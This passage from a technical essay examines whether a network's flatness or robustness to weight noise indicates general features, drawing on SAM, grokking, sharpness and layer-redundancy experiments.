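With 50,000 examples and 8 features, this factor is about 0.16. With 512 features it is 0.96, so the examples reduce the limit by only 4%. The theorem has to cover every reasonably smooth distribution, and Petzka and colleagues expect real data to be much easier than the worst case.

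### Constant labels near the training examples

A noise test keeps each training label fixed while the weights change. The identity implies that the test measures whether the network still gives the training label to the altered features. Feature robustness requires the correct label for those features, which may be different. The two agree only if labels are locally constant, meaning that the correct label does not change within the cloud of altered features around each training example.

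Assuming that nearby inputs share a label is usually reasonable for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. The assumption fails for parity, where each input is a string of, say, twenty entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. Flipping any one entry reverses the label, so each string's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. A network that classifies a string correctly and gives its nearest neighbours the same answer is therefore wrong about all of those neighbours.

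When the features are the raw entries, no cloud size satisfies both the constant-label condition and representativeness. Each string is then a vector of length √20, or about 4.5, and flipping one entry moves it a distance of 2. Clouds with a radius below 45% of that length therefore contain no other valid string. Their labels are constant, but they cover none of the strings the network will be tested on, so they are not representative. Larger clouds reach neighbouring strings, whose labels differ from that of the string at the centre.

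The outcome is different if the lower layers have already computed the product and pass on a single feature, +1 or −1. All strings with the same label then share a feature value, and the label is constant around each value. Whether labels are locally constant therefore depends on the features as well as the task.

Petzka and colleagues tested the condition on artificial data. They drew points from four clusters in a feature space, two for each class, and varied the distance between the clusters. For each distance, they generated 100 datasets and trained a linear classifier on 500 points from each. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap when the clusters were further apart, and the correlation disappeared when points with different labels lay close together. This agrees with the theory, but Petzka and colleagues point out that moving the clusters apart also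 makes a random sample more representative. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of constant labels.

Tasks with numerical answers pose an even greater problem for the theory. A house price that varies smoothly with the features, for example, changes a little within every cloud. This change can affect the loss in proportion to δ, whereas flatness contributes only in proportion to δ². For small clouds, the change in the target can therefore matter much more than the flatness of the solution.

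### Features that represent the data

Representativeness is the more demanding condition. It requires the features of new inputs to fall near those of training examples, in about the right proportions. If labels are also locally constant, most new inputs will be close in feature space to training examples of the same class. Features with that property are already general in the everyday sense, because almost any sensible classifier built on them would do well on a test set. Using the theorem to infer general features from robustness therefore assumes most of the conclusion.

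Two networks for the parity task show why the assumption matters. Both have the same final layer, which takes a single feature as input. In the first network, the lower layers compute the product of the entries. In the second, they look up the string in a table of training examples and output its label, or +1 if the string is not in the table. The two networks produce identical features for every training example, so any given noise in the final layer's weights changes their training loss by the same amount, and their relative flatness is also the same. Yet the first network classifies every new string correctly, while the second classifies only about half correctly.

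The theory assumes that a target function exists on the features, meaning that inputs with the same features must have the same label. This excludes the lookup network, where new strings of both classes share the feature value +1. Petzka and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say it means that the features are reasonable and have kept the information needed for the answer. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), which uses grokking to test relative flatness, also stresses that a flat network with unrepresentative features does not generalise. It describes a network that gathers the training examples of each class at a single point and sends test examples to the wrong points.

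Nobody can compute representativeness exactly without knowing the true distribution. Petzka and colleagues estimated it by fitting a model of the feature density to part of the training set and measuring its error on the rest. In another experiment with artificial clusters, this estimate plus relative flatness came close to the actual generalisation gap, though the sum is no longer guaranteed to bound it. An experimenter with fresh labelled data can measure generalisation directly by running the network on it, and doesn't need the noise test to establish it.

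### Error on the same distribution

If their premises hold, both arguments bound a network's error on new inputs from the same distribution as the training set. Neither covers transfer to other tasks, which is what Yosinski and colleagues mean by "general", and neither identifies how the network finds its answers.

Petzka and colleagues describe their theory as based solely on interpolation, and note that its convergence rate is consistent with that of a nearest-neighbour method. Arpit and colleagues used nearest neighbours as their model of memorisation. A network that stored every training example and compared new inputs with them could satisfy the theorem whenever its features placed similar cases together.

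In the artificial experiment on constant labels by Petzka and colleagues, flatness tracked generalisation even though the features were not learned. They gave the lower four layers random weights, trained only the final classifier, and then constructed inputs that the random layers would turn into well-separated clusters. In a PAC-Bayes bound, if w₀ is the initial setting, a layer that never moved adds nothing to the divergence. For the same error under noise, the guarantee is therefore better the less the network's layers have learned.

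A network can also satisfy the theorems' premises with the wrong features. Suppose that every photograph of a cow, in the training set and in later use, shows grass, and no other photograph does. A network that detects grass could tolerate a lot of weight noise, stay close to its initial weights and have representative features with locally constant labels. Its error on such photographs would be as low as the theorems allow, but it would miss a cow on a beach.

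## Flat solutions that memorise and sharp solutions that generalise

A network at a flat minimum tolerates small weight changes whatever its features are like. If memorising networks can also reach flat minima, flatness alone could explain why a representation survived a perturbation, and premise 3 of the argument would fail. Ordinary training gives some reason to expect that they can. It estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes the resulting noise as tending to drive networks out of sharp minima. This process depends only on the training loss, so it could move both memorising and generalising networks to flat minima.

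Some researchers have trained networks to reach flat solutions and checked whether the networks generalised, while others have trained networks to reach sharp solutions and checked whether they stopped generalising.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

The usual way to train for flatness is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training lowers L(w), the loss at the current weights w. SAM lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

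minimise over w the maximum of L(w + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Each training step has two parts. The program computes the slope of the loss, ∇L(w), and takes a trial step of length ρ straight uphill:

ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

SAM then computes the slope at w + ε, goes back to w, and steps downhill using this second slope. It therefore needs two slope calculations per step, where ordinary training needs one.

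For example, suppose the loss depends on two weights, u and v, and equals ½(100u² + v²), so that it curves a hundred times more sharply in u than in v. At u = v = 0.1, the slopes are 10 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.05, the trial step is almost entirely in u, and the slopes after it are about 15 and 0.1005. SAM updates the weights using these new slopes, so its step is 50% larger than ordinary training's in u but only 0.5% larger in v. The larger step in u can make the weights overshoot and leave a sharp minimum where ordinary training would have settled.

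However, SAM does not guarantee a flat result. To first order, the highest loss within distance ρ of the weights w is L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, which depends on the slope of the loss but not its curvature. SAM also uses this approximation to choose its trial step, and the approximation gets less accurate as ρ grows. Anyone who uses SAM to study flatness therefore has to measure the curvature afterwards.

### Training against flatness

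Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps with weight decay, and averaged the results over three runs with different random starting points. Throughout training they tracked relative flatness, which multiplies a layer's curvature by the size of its weights, so a high value indicates a sharp solution. It stayed high while the network was memorising and fell steeply at about the time the network began to generalise.

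Timing alone can't show that flatness causes generalisation, so Han and colleagues also trained networks to be sharp, by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness from the loss. An image network trained this way on CIFAR-10 still classified nearly all its training images correctly, but its accuracy on held-out images settled at about 60%, compared with 78% under ordinary training. The effect was smaller on other tasks. A vision transformer reached about 38% instead of 43% on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. Two small language models, fine-tuned to grade the sentiment of sentences, reached 38% and 37% instead of 44% and 45%. The pattern was the same for all three seeds.

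When Han and colleagues removed the reward for sharpness halfway through training, validation accuracy recovered to its normal level. On CIFAR-10, relative flatness fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. They compare this recovery to grokking and conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. But they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay when they removed the reward. Weight decay can cause grokking by itself, so the recovery does not isolate the effect of flatness.

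The lower accuracy while the reward was active is better evidence, although the reward did more than sharpen the solution. It also encouraged large final weights and uncertain predictions, because a classifier with both has high relative flatness. Han and colleagues had to normalise the features and cap the size of the final weights to keep training stable. They checked that neither change affected ordinary training.

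Two variations in their appendix are evidence against flatness being strictly necessary for generalisation, because they show that a network can be much sharper than usual and generalise almost as well. With a reward one tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network remained sharp, but its validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a tighter cap on the weights, the relative flatness measure was again high, which indicates a sharp solution, and accuracy was about 75%.

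### Flat transformers that went on memorising

Harwani ran the opposite test in a single-author preprint, using SAM to see whether flatness would cause grokking. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers (about 227,000 and 427,000 weights) on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers as training data. The runs used weight decay, SAM, both, or neither, with five seeds for each setting and nine values of ρ from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as grokked once its training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%.

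None of the 180 runs with SAM alone grokked, but 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, did. The table shows some results for one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Lower values in the last two columns mean a flatter solution.

| Training method | Runs that grokked | Average epochs needed | Final validation accuracy | Largest curvature | Relative flatness |
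|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | – | 25.9% | 0.0017 | 26.8 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | – | 34.0% | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 99.9% | 0.157 | 15.2 |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 2,798 | 100.0% | 0.731 | 741 |

The networks trained with SAM alone were the flattest by both measures. Their largest curvature was about 16,000 times smaller than with weight decay, so they should tolerate small weight noise extremely well. Harwani did not add noise to them, but the published figures allow an estimate. The squares of their weights add up to roughly 5,500, so noise of 1% of each weight should raise the training loss by no more than about 0.000003 on average. If the curvature stays as low over the distance that the noise moves the weights, these networks would pass a noise test despite having failed to generalise, contrary to Premise 2, under which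 they should break.

Networks trained with SAM alone still generalised partially, with average validation accuracies of 28% to 45%, depending on the setting, whereas guessing would give about 1%. Harwani does not state how long these runs lasted, so some might have grokked with more training.

Harwani presents the result as a challenge to Han and colleagues, who never claimed that flatness is sufficient. Their theory also requires representative features, and they found that an estimate of representativeness improved as validation accuracy first rose. The networks in the bottom row of the table are a more direct challenge. They generalised perfectly with a relative flatness of 741, while those trained with neither method had a value of 26.8 and did not generalise. Han and colleagues could reply that their claim concerns changes within one network's training, not comparisons between networks.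 But such a claim is of little use for judging a single trained network, because it doesn't specify how flat the network has to be.

### Confidence and the two measures

Each side also has an objection to the other's way of measuring flatness. Harwani points out that relative flatness changes with a classifier's confidence, even if the predicted classes stay the same. A theorem by Han and colleagues illustrates the problem. It concerns neural collapse, a state in which all training examples of a class have the same representation in the last hidden layer and the centres of the classes are evenly spaced. For k classes whose centres lie a distance M from their common mean, and final weights of scale β, relative flatness is at most

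β²k³M⁴ exp(−βM²k/(k − 1)).

With ten classes and M = 1, this limit is about 1.5 for β = 10 and 0.00009 for β = 20. Doubling the final weights can therefore make the network look thousands of times flatter without changing its features.

The proof uses only the training examples and does not require their labels to be correct. The theorem would therefore also apply to a network trained on random labels if its training examples collapsed in this way. Such a network could be arbitrarily flat and still do no better than chance on new inputs. Harwani also cites a 2023 paper by Wen, Li and Ma, who argued that sharpness alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

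Han and colleagues, writing before Harwani, object to ordinary curvature measures because rescaling the weights changes them. This objection applies to the largest curvature, which Harwani reports both on its own and divided by the sum of the squared weights. Dividing makes the measure more sensitive to rescaling, because scaling up all the weights usually lowers the curvature already. A correction has to multiply by the size of the weights instead. The main result does not depend on the choice of measure, since the networks trained with SAM alone were also the flattest in relative flatness.

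However, confidence affects both measures. It may account for much of the flatness in Harwani's memorising networks, because without weight decay nothing stops their weights from growing after they fit every training example. These networks could pass a noise test because their large margins keep the noise from changing their answers. But the test would be detecting confidence on the training set, which a memorising network can easily acquire.

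### How SAM sped up grokking

Combining SAM with weight decay produced grokking in as few as a quarter of the epochs required with weight decay alone. Harwani takes this as evidence that flatness speeds up generalisation when something else is already causing it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each SAM step needs two gradient calculations, so a fourfold reduction in epochs reduces computation roughly twofold. For two-layer transformers, the best speed-ups were 2.0× and 1.6×, and in one setting SAM slowed grokking slightly. Harwani describes the figures as medians over matched seeds, but they equal the ratios of the average times, which one unusually slow run can distort. With weight decay alone, grokking took 11,169 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of about 4,700.

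It is also unclear whether flatness was responsible. In the one-layer transformers, adding SAM to weight decay produced a sharper final solution (higher relative flatness) at every ρ tested. SAM may have kept the networks flatter earlier in training, but we can't tell from the final measurements.

Harwani found similar speed-ups with images and text, using three seeds. In some of these experiments the threshold for generalisation was low. For networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, it was 54% validation accuracy, barely above guessing.

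### Two networks with the same total curvature

To explain why weight decay matters more than flatness, Harwani analyses the two hand-built networks introduced earlier, the lookup table and the shared rule. In a small example, each input x is a string of ten values, each +1 or −1, the correct answer is x₁x₂, and there are 100 training strings. Each neuron outputs a·relu(w·x + b), and the network adds up these outputs.

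In the memorising network, each neuron stores one training string. The neuron's weights w equal that string, its bias b is −9, and its output weight a is the correct answer. On the stored string, w·x is 10, so the relu receives 10 − 9 = 1 and the neuron outputs the answer. Any other string differs in at least one entry, so w·x is at most 8 and the relu returns zero.

The general network has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two entries. Each neuron has weights of plus or minus one on those entries, zeros on the other eight, and a bias of −1. Its relu receives 2 − 1 = 1 when both entries match the neuron's weights and a negative number otherwise.

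Suppose the loss is half the average squared error. For a network that fits every example exactly, the trace of the Hessian is then the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. In both networks, only one neuron is active for each string. The output has a slope of 1 with respect to a, and plus or minus 1 with respect to b and each of the ten entries of w. The eight zero weights in the general network count because changing them would change the output. The trace is therefore 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 for both networks.

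The memorising network has much larger weights. The squared weights of each memorising neuron add up to 10 + 81 + 1 = 92, or 9,200 for all 100 neurons. Those of each general neuron add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, or 16 for all four. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the general network, while the trace favours neither.

Harwani does not consider noise proportional to each weight, but we can calculate its effect by multiplying each weight's curvature by the square of that weight. Zero weights then no longer contribute. The total is 92 for the memorising network and 4 for the general one, so noise of 1% raises the loss by about 0.0046 in the memorising network and 0.0002 in the general one, a 23-fold difference. Most of this difference comes from the memorising network's bias of −9, which has to cancel nearly all of a sum of 10. An error of 1% in either the bias or the sum changes the remainder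 of 1 by about 10%.

The general network is less robust than the memorising one under worst-case noise of a fixed length, although it is more robust under proportional noise and equally robust under equal noise on every weight. In the memorising network every example has its own neuron, so the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions and the largest value is 12/100 = 0.12. In the general network at least 25 examples share a neuron, and a change that harms one of them harms the others in the same way. Its largest curvature is therefore at least 1, more than eight times as high. This calculation is not in Harwani's paper either.

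Even proportional noise does not always detect failure to generalise. Suppose each neuron in the general network reads all ten entries instead of two. The network then needs 1,024 neurons, one for each possible string. It still answers every string correctly, but its total under proportional noise is 92, the same as for the memorising network. In these constructions the total depends only on how many entries each neuron reads, so it reflects how narrowly specialised the neurons are, which relates to the mechanism, rather than how well the network does on a test set.

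Harwani uses the same networks to explain why SAM speeds up grokking. Ordinary gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the largest curvature is below 2/η. In Harwani's approximation, SAM behaves as if a curvature h were h(1 + γh), where γ is positive and grows with ρ, so SAM cannot settle at some minima where ordinary descent can. Harwani also varies the scale r of the neurons. Halving their incoming weights and biases and doubling their output weights leaves the memorising network's answers unchanged, but reduces its total squared weight from 9,200 to 2,675 and raises its largest curvature from 0.12 to 0.44. If 2/η is 0.5 and γ is 1, ordinary descent can settle at the rescaled network, but SAM cannot because the effective curvature is 0.64.

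This explains how SAM could move training away from a memorising network once weight decay has shrunk its weights. It doesn't explain why training would then settle in the general network, whose largest curvature is always at least as high as the memorising network's at the same scale. In the example, the general network's largest curvature is at least 3, which is too high for ordinary descent to settle there either. Harwani attributes the choice between the two solutions to weight decay, but limits that claim to the type of optimiser used in the experiments.

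### Longer training and greater sensitivity

A network can also generalise better while tolerating less weight noise. As described earlier, language models became more sensitive to weight noise the longer they trained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports controlled experiments on models with 15 to 90 million weights, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run, so differences in the final learning rate could not explain the results.

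They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better models. With more training, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell and then rose, as the extra damage from the noise came to outweigh the improvement from training. The turning point came sooner with stronger noise. A rise of 0.1 in the loss adds about 4.2 to a perplexity of 40 but only 3.2 to a perplexity of 30, so using perplexity does not create the effect and, if anything, understates the damage to the better models.

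The noise scale matters more. The researchers set the noise in proportion to the spread of each weight's initial distribution, not to the size of the trained weights. If weights grow during training, the noise becomes smaller relative to them, which could make longer-trained models look more robust. Larger weights in one layer also magnify the errors that noise causes in another, which could have the opposite effect.

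The paper's theoretical model shows the second effect clearly. It is a network of two d × d weight matrices, with no non-linear steps, that learns to reproduce a fixed matrix. Training picks up the features of that matrix one at a time, starting with the strongest. Here a feature is a direction in which the matrix acts, and its strength is σ. Learning a feature lowers the squared error by σ², but it also adds σ to the total squared weight of each matrix. With noise of standard deviation γ on every weight, this extra weight raises the average error by 2dγ²σ. The net change in the noisy network's error is

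(2dγ² − σ)σ,

which is positive for any feature weaker than 2dγ².

With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's error by 0.8. Learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01, although it lowers the undisturbed network's error by 0.01. In this model, sensitivity increases only because the weights grow, and they grow because the network is learning something true about its task.

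Noise proportional to each weight would give a different result. If both matrices are diagonal, noise of 5% of each weight adds only about 0.005σ² to the error for each feature learned, while learning the feature removes σ². Each new feature therefore lowers the noisy network's error, and the turning point disappears.

The explanation may not fully apply to language models, which usually rescale their activations between layers. If the weights just before a rescaling step grow, a fixed amount of noise affects the output less. Repeating the experiment with noise proportional to the trained weights would show how much of the sensitivity comes from the size of the weights.

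For larger models, the evidence concerns fine-tuning on a narrower task, not random noise. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, did up to 3% worse on a standard test if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the version with more training was better. OLMo-7B showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so a similar decline might appear with much longer training.

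### Sharper image classifiers with higher accuracy

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects how tightly the task constrains the function a network has to learn. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate 100 points on two concentric circles. Networks trained on partly random labels reached sharper minima, as earlier work on memorisation had found. They then restored the correct labels and moved the inner circle closer to the outer one, training 100 networks at each distance. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, but the minima were sharper when the gap was narrower, as measured by both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. A sharp minimum may therefore mean only that the classes lie close together.

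The networks trained on random labels were still sharper by orders of magnitude, as measured by relative flatness. They had also trained for 20,000 epochs instead of 300, so memorisation may not be the only cause of the difference.

In a larger experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with methods meant to improve generalisation. They used ten seeds and gave every method the same initial weights and order of training data. One method, augmentation, randomly rotates and crops the training images. The noise column in the table gives the average change in loss over 100 small weight perturbations, divided by SAM's radius ρ.

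| Training method | Test accuracy | Change in loss under weight noise | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.000014 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.000058 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.19 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.13 | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were nearly 10,000 times as sensitive to weight noise as the baseline. Someone who treated robustness as a sign of general features would choose the network with 72% accuracy over the one with 91%. SAM also made the baseline sharper here, but in Harwani's experiments it generally made networks without weight decay flatter.

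Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the better networks are sharper because they have learned more complex functions, but they did not measure complexity independently. Confidence is again a plausible alternative explanation. The baseline networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, so growing confidence could make them look flatter. The networks trained with augmentation and SAM got about 2% of the training images wrong, and growing confidence would have raised the loss on those images. Comparing networks with equal training loss would help to separate the two explanations. So would dividing the networks' output scores by their spread, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did.

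Sharper networks did not always generalise better. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made the networks sharper and slightly less accurate. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and left the networks slightly flatter than the baseline. Mason-Williams and colleagues found no level of sharpness that was best for every architecture and dataset.

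## Redundancy as an explanation of robustness

Redundancy may explain why the loss rises so little when the weights move, which flatness does not. In a redundant network, several parts carry the same information, so the network can lose one without harm. Redundancy casts doubt on premise 3, the claim that only generalisable features explain the robustness, because a network can store memorised answers redundantly too.

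### Redundancy, flatness and degeneracy

A redundant network need not be flat. For example, a network that has to output 1 could use a single weight of 1, or it could add up 25 weights of 1/25 each, so that deleting one removes only 4% of the output. But if the loss is half the squared error, the trace of the Hessian is 1 for the single-weight network and 25 for the redundant one. Adding noise of size 0.05 to every weight moves the redundant network's output by about 0.25, five times as much as the single-weight network's. If the noise is instead 5% of each weight, the redundant network's output moves by 0.01 and the single-weight network's by 0.05. A flat solution can also lack redundancy, for example if it is flat only because the network is very confident about its training examples.

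Degeneracy means that different parts can do the same job in different ways. One part of a language model might identify a text as French from its accents, and another from its common words. Damage that ruins one method may spare the other, whereas identical copies tend to fail under the same disturbance.

### Why copying protects any content

Averaging protects stored answers much as majority voting protected the lookup table with 101 copies. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no answer as +1 or −1 and reads it with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The reading has the wrong sign about 2.3% of the time. If the network averages 25 copies, each disturbed independently, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5/√25 = 0.1. The noise would then have to exceed ten standard deviations to flip the sign, which practically never happens. The calculation is the same whether the network looked the answer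 up in a table of training examples or computed it by a rule.

It does depend on the disturbances being independent. If the noise in any two copies has correlation c, the average of n copies has variance

σ²(c + (1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.1, the standard deviation for 25 copies is 0.18, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.16. With c = 1, copying gives no protection. The same kind of limit applies to groups of neurons. *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021) gives an example in which 1,000 neurons with correlated noise reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, compared with 1,000 if their noise were independent.

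### Deleting blocks from residual networks

A layer with more neurons than its task requires has room for duplicates, and dropout encouraged even the memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues to make them. Skip connections may be another source of redundancy. Since each block of a residual network outputs x + F(x), two blocks in a row produce

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)).

In a residual network with two blocks, the input can reach the output through both blocks, either one, or neither. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) point out in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that n blocks create 2ⁿ such paths. Deleting a block but keeping its skip connection removes only half of them.

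"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" (Veit et al., 2016) describes an experiment on a residual network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one block, without retraining, did not noticeably change the error, except for a modest rise when the block was one that changes the size of the representation. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting more blocks from the residual network raised its error smoothly, to about 20% with ten blocks gone. Swapping blocks also raised the error smoothly.

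Veit and colleagues compare the paths to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. But the number of paths exaggerates the redundancy, because all 2⁵⁴ of them reuse the same 54 sets of weights. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is an error). The network still classifies most images correctly, so many paths must contribute very little.

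Some blocks may also be idle rather than redundant. Zhang and colleagues' networks did almost as well on CIFAR10 when they lacked most of their blocks from the start. Deleting several blocks together helps distinguish the two cases, because a network can lose all its idle blocks without performing worse. The rise to 20% indicates that the ten blocks were not all idle, but it does not establish that they were redundant, since ten small, separate losses could add up to the same rise.

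The expansion into paths follows from the architecture alone. It also holds for a residual network trained on random labels, so the fact that a network still works without one block does not show what the other blocks learned.

### Compensation in language models

Transformers have skip connections too. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, which the model uses to score every possible next word.

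McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. The score of the model's preferred next word usually fell by less than the layer had contributed, because a later attention layer contributed more than before, and later feed-forward layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for this kind of repair.

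Unlike a redundant copy, which contributes all the time, a backup of this kind contributes fully only after damage, so an experimenter who looks for duplicates in the undamaged network can miss it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and tested several models on ordinary text. On average, the rest of the model compensated for only part of the removed head's effect, and the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the damaged model did better than the intact one.

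Possibly 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its size. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head lowers the score to 14.5, but it also makes the total smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. If this scales everything up by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, which recovers more than half of the loss without any part of the network holding a spare copy of what the head contributed.

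Layers also partly cancel each other in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean opposite directions. The more a layer added, the more the next one removed. If a layer adds 1 and the next removes 0.3 of it, deleting the first reduces the total by only 0.7. This pattern develops during training, and OLMo 7B did not yet show it after 5% of its training. But GPT-2 lacks the pattern and is still robust to losing a layer, so cancellation can't be the general explanation.

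### Deleting and swapping layers of language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, although deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, which Lad and colleagues tentatively attribute to GPT-2's training with dropout and its smaller layers.

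These results do not show that the layers are copies of each other. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) warns that similar representations do not establish that layers are redundant in function. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Removing the layer that looked most dispensable by representation similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%. Removing a layer chosen by how little the output changed when two layers swapped places raised it by only 2.5%.

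In the same model, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that skipping layers beyond the 25th made little difference, while running layers 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy on a subset of a knowledge and reasoning test. The improvement suggests these layers refine the representation step by step, since repeating the same information probably would not help.

The choice of task matters even more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, also removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell gradually. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, collapsed after the removal of one layer and was near zero with 10% removed. Small errors can build up over a long solution. If the damage causes a fatal mistake in one step out of a thousand, a 2,000-step solution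 will avoid such mistakes only 14% of the time.

Some damage appears in a single step, so accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-weight Llama model for the first part of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a single layer near the middle substantially reduced its accuracy. When they removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the model, it recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required a written answer.

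This fits poorly with the inference from robustness to general features. Arithmetic follows a general rule, yet it broke more easily than the recall of facts. The comparison is not a clean test of premise 2, because multiple-choice questions tolerate more error, many facts help answer more than one question, and a model may recall some sums instead of computing them. But it shows that a model can look highly redundant on one measure and lack essential parts on another.

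### Redundant groups of neurons and generalisation

A defender of the inference could accept that redundancy explains the robustness but argue that redundancy is itself a sign of general features. The best evidence for this argument comes from *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021). They trained wide image classifiers, then kept a random selection of neurons in the last hidden layer and switched off the rest without retraining. They tried 500 random selections for each number of neurons kept.

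On CIFAR-10, about 100 randomly chosen neurons of the layer's 512 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. The layer therefore contained roughly five groups that could each do this alone. Doimo and colleagues could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from one such group with a linear formula, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. They call these groups clones.

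Doimo and colleagues compared the test error of each selection with that of an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks. Once a selection was large enough to count as a clone, its excess error fell in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons halved it. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces error at the same rate. They propose that very wide networks generalise well because their extra neurons copy useful features instead of fitting irrelevant details.

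Clones appeared only in wide networks trained with weight decay until they made no training errors. The widest ImageNet network, with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, still misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones. Yet it was the most accurate ImageNet network, at 79.5%, so a network can generalise well without clones. On CIFAR-10, most of the fall in test error also came before the clones had fully formed. This suggests that copying improves features that are already good, since averaging noisy copies of a wrong answer would only make that answer more consistent.

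Doimo and colleagues did not train networks on random labels, so they did not test whether clones also form when a network memorises its answers. Networks trained on random labels could probably meet the conditions for clones to form, since *SNIP* (2018) reports that a small network fitted random MNIST labels even with a penalty on large weights.

*Frivolous Units* (2019) comes closer to the missing test by comparing AlexNet and ResNet56 networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. With both kinds of label, the networks developed neurons that duplicated others and neurons that could be removed without much effect. With random labels, the number of duplicate neurons grew faster than the network itself in both architectures, but the number of removable neurons did so only in AlexNet.

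Redundancy therefore does not require general features in the everyday sense, since these networks had to memorise their labels. However, duplicated neurons may not be clones in Doimo and colleagues' sense, and may not hold memorised answers. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* found that such networks also learn the structure of the images, so some of the duplicates could be copies of ordinary image features.

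### Tests for redundancy

An experimenter can test whether redundancy explains a network's robustness by disturbing all the suspected copies together. To find the copies, she can look for neurons whose activations predict each other, as Doimo and colleagues did, or for parts that contribute more after another part fails, as McGrath and colleagues did. If damaging one copy is harmless but damaging all of them is not, redundancy probably protected the network. If even the joint damage is harmless, either the task did not need those parts or the network can get the information elsewhere, perhaps by different means. Veit and colleagues ran a test of this kind by deleting many blocks, and Zhang and colleagues ran one by resetting layers jointly.

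Damaging all the copies together doesn't show whether they were general, because destroying every copy of a general feature also destroys its usefulness. A better comparison would reduce a normally trained network and a random-label network to one copy each, then add noise of the same relative size to both networks' weights. If the normally trained network still tolerated more noise, redundancy would not be the whole explanation. Doimo and colleagues' method could isolate the copies, but they did not add noise to the copies.

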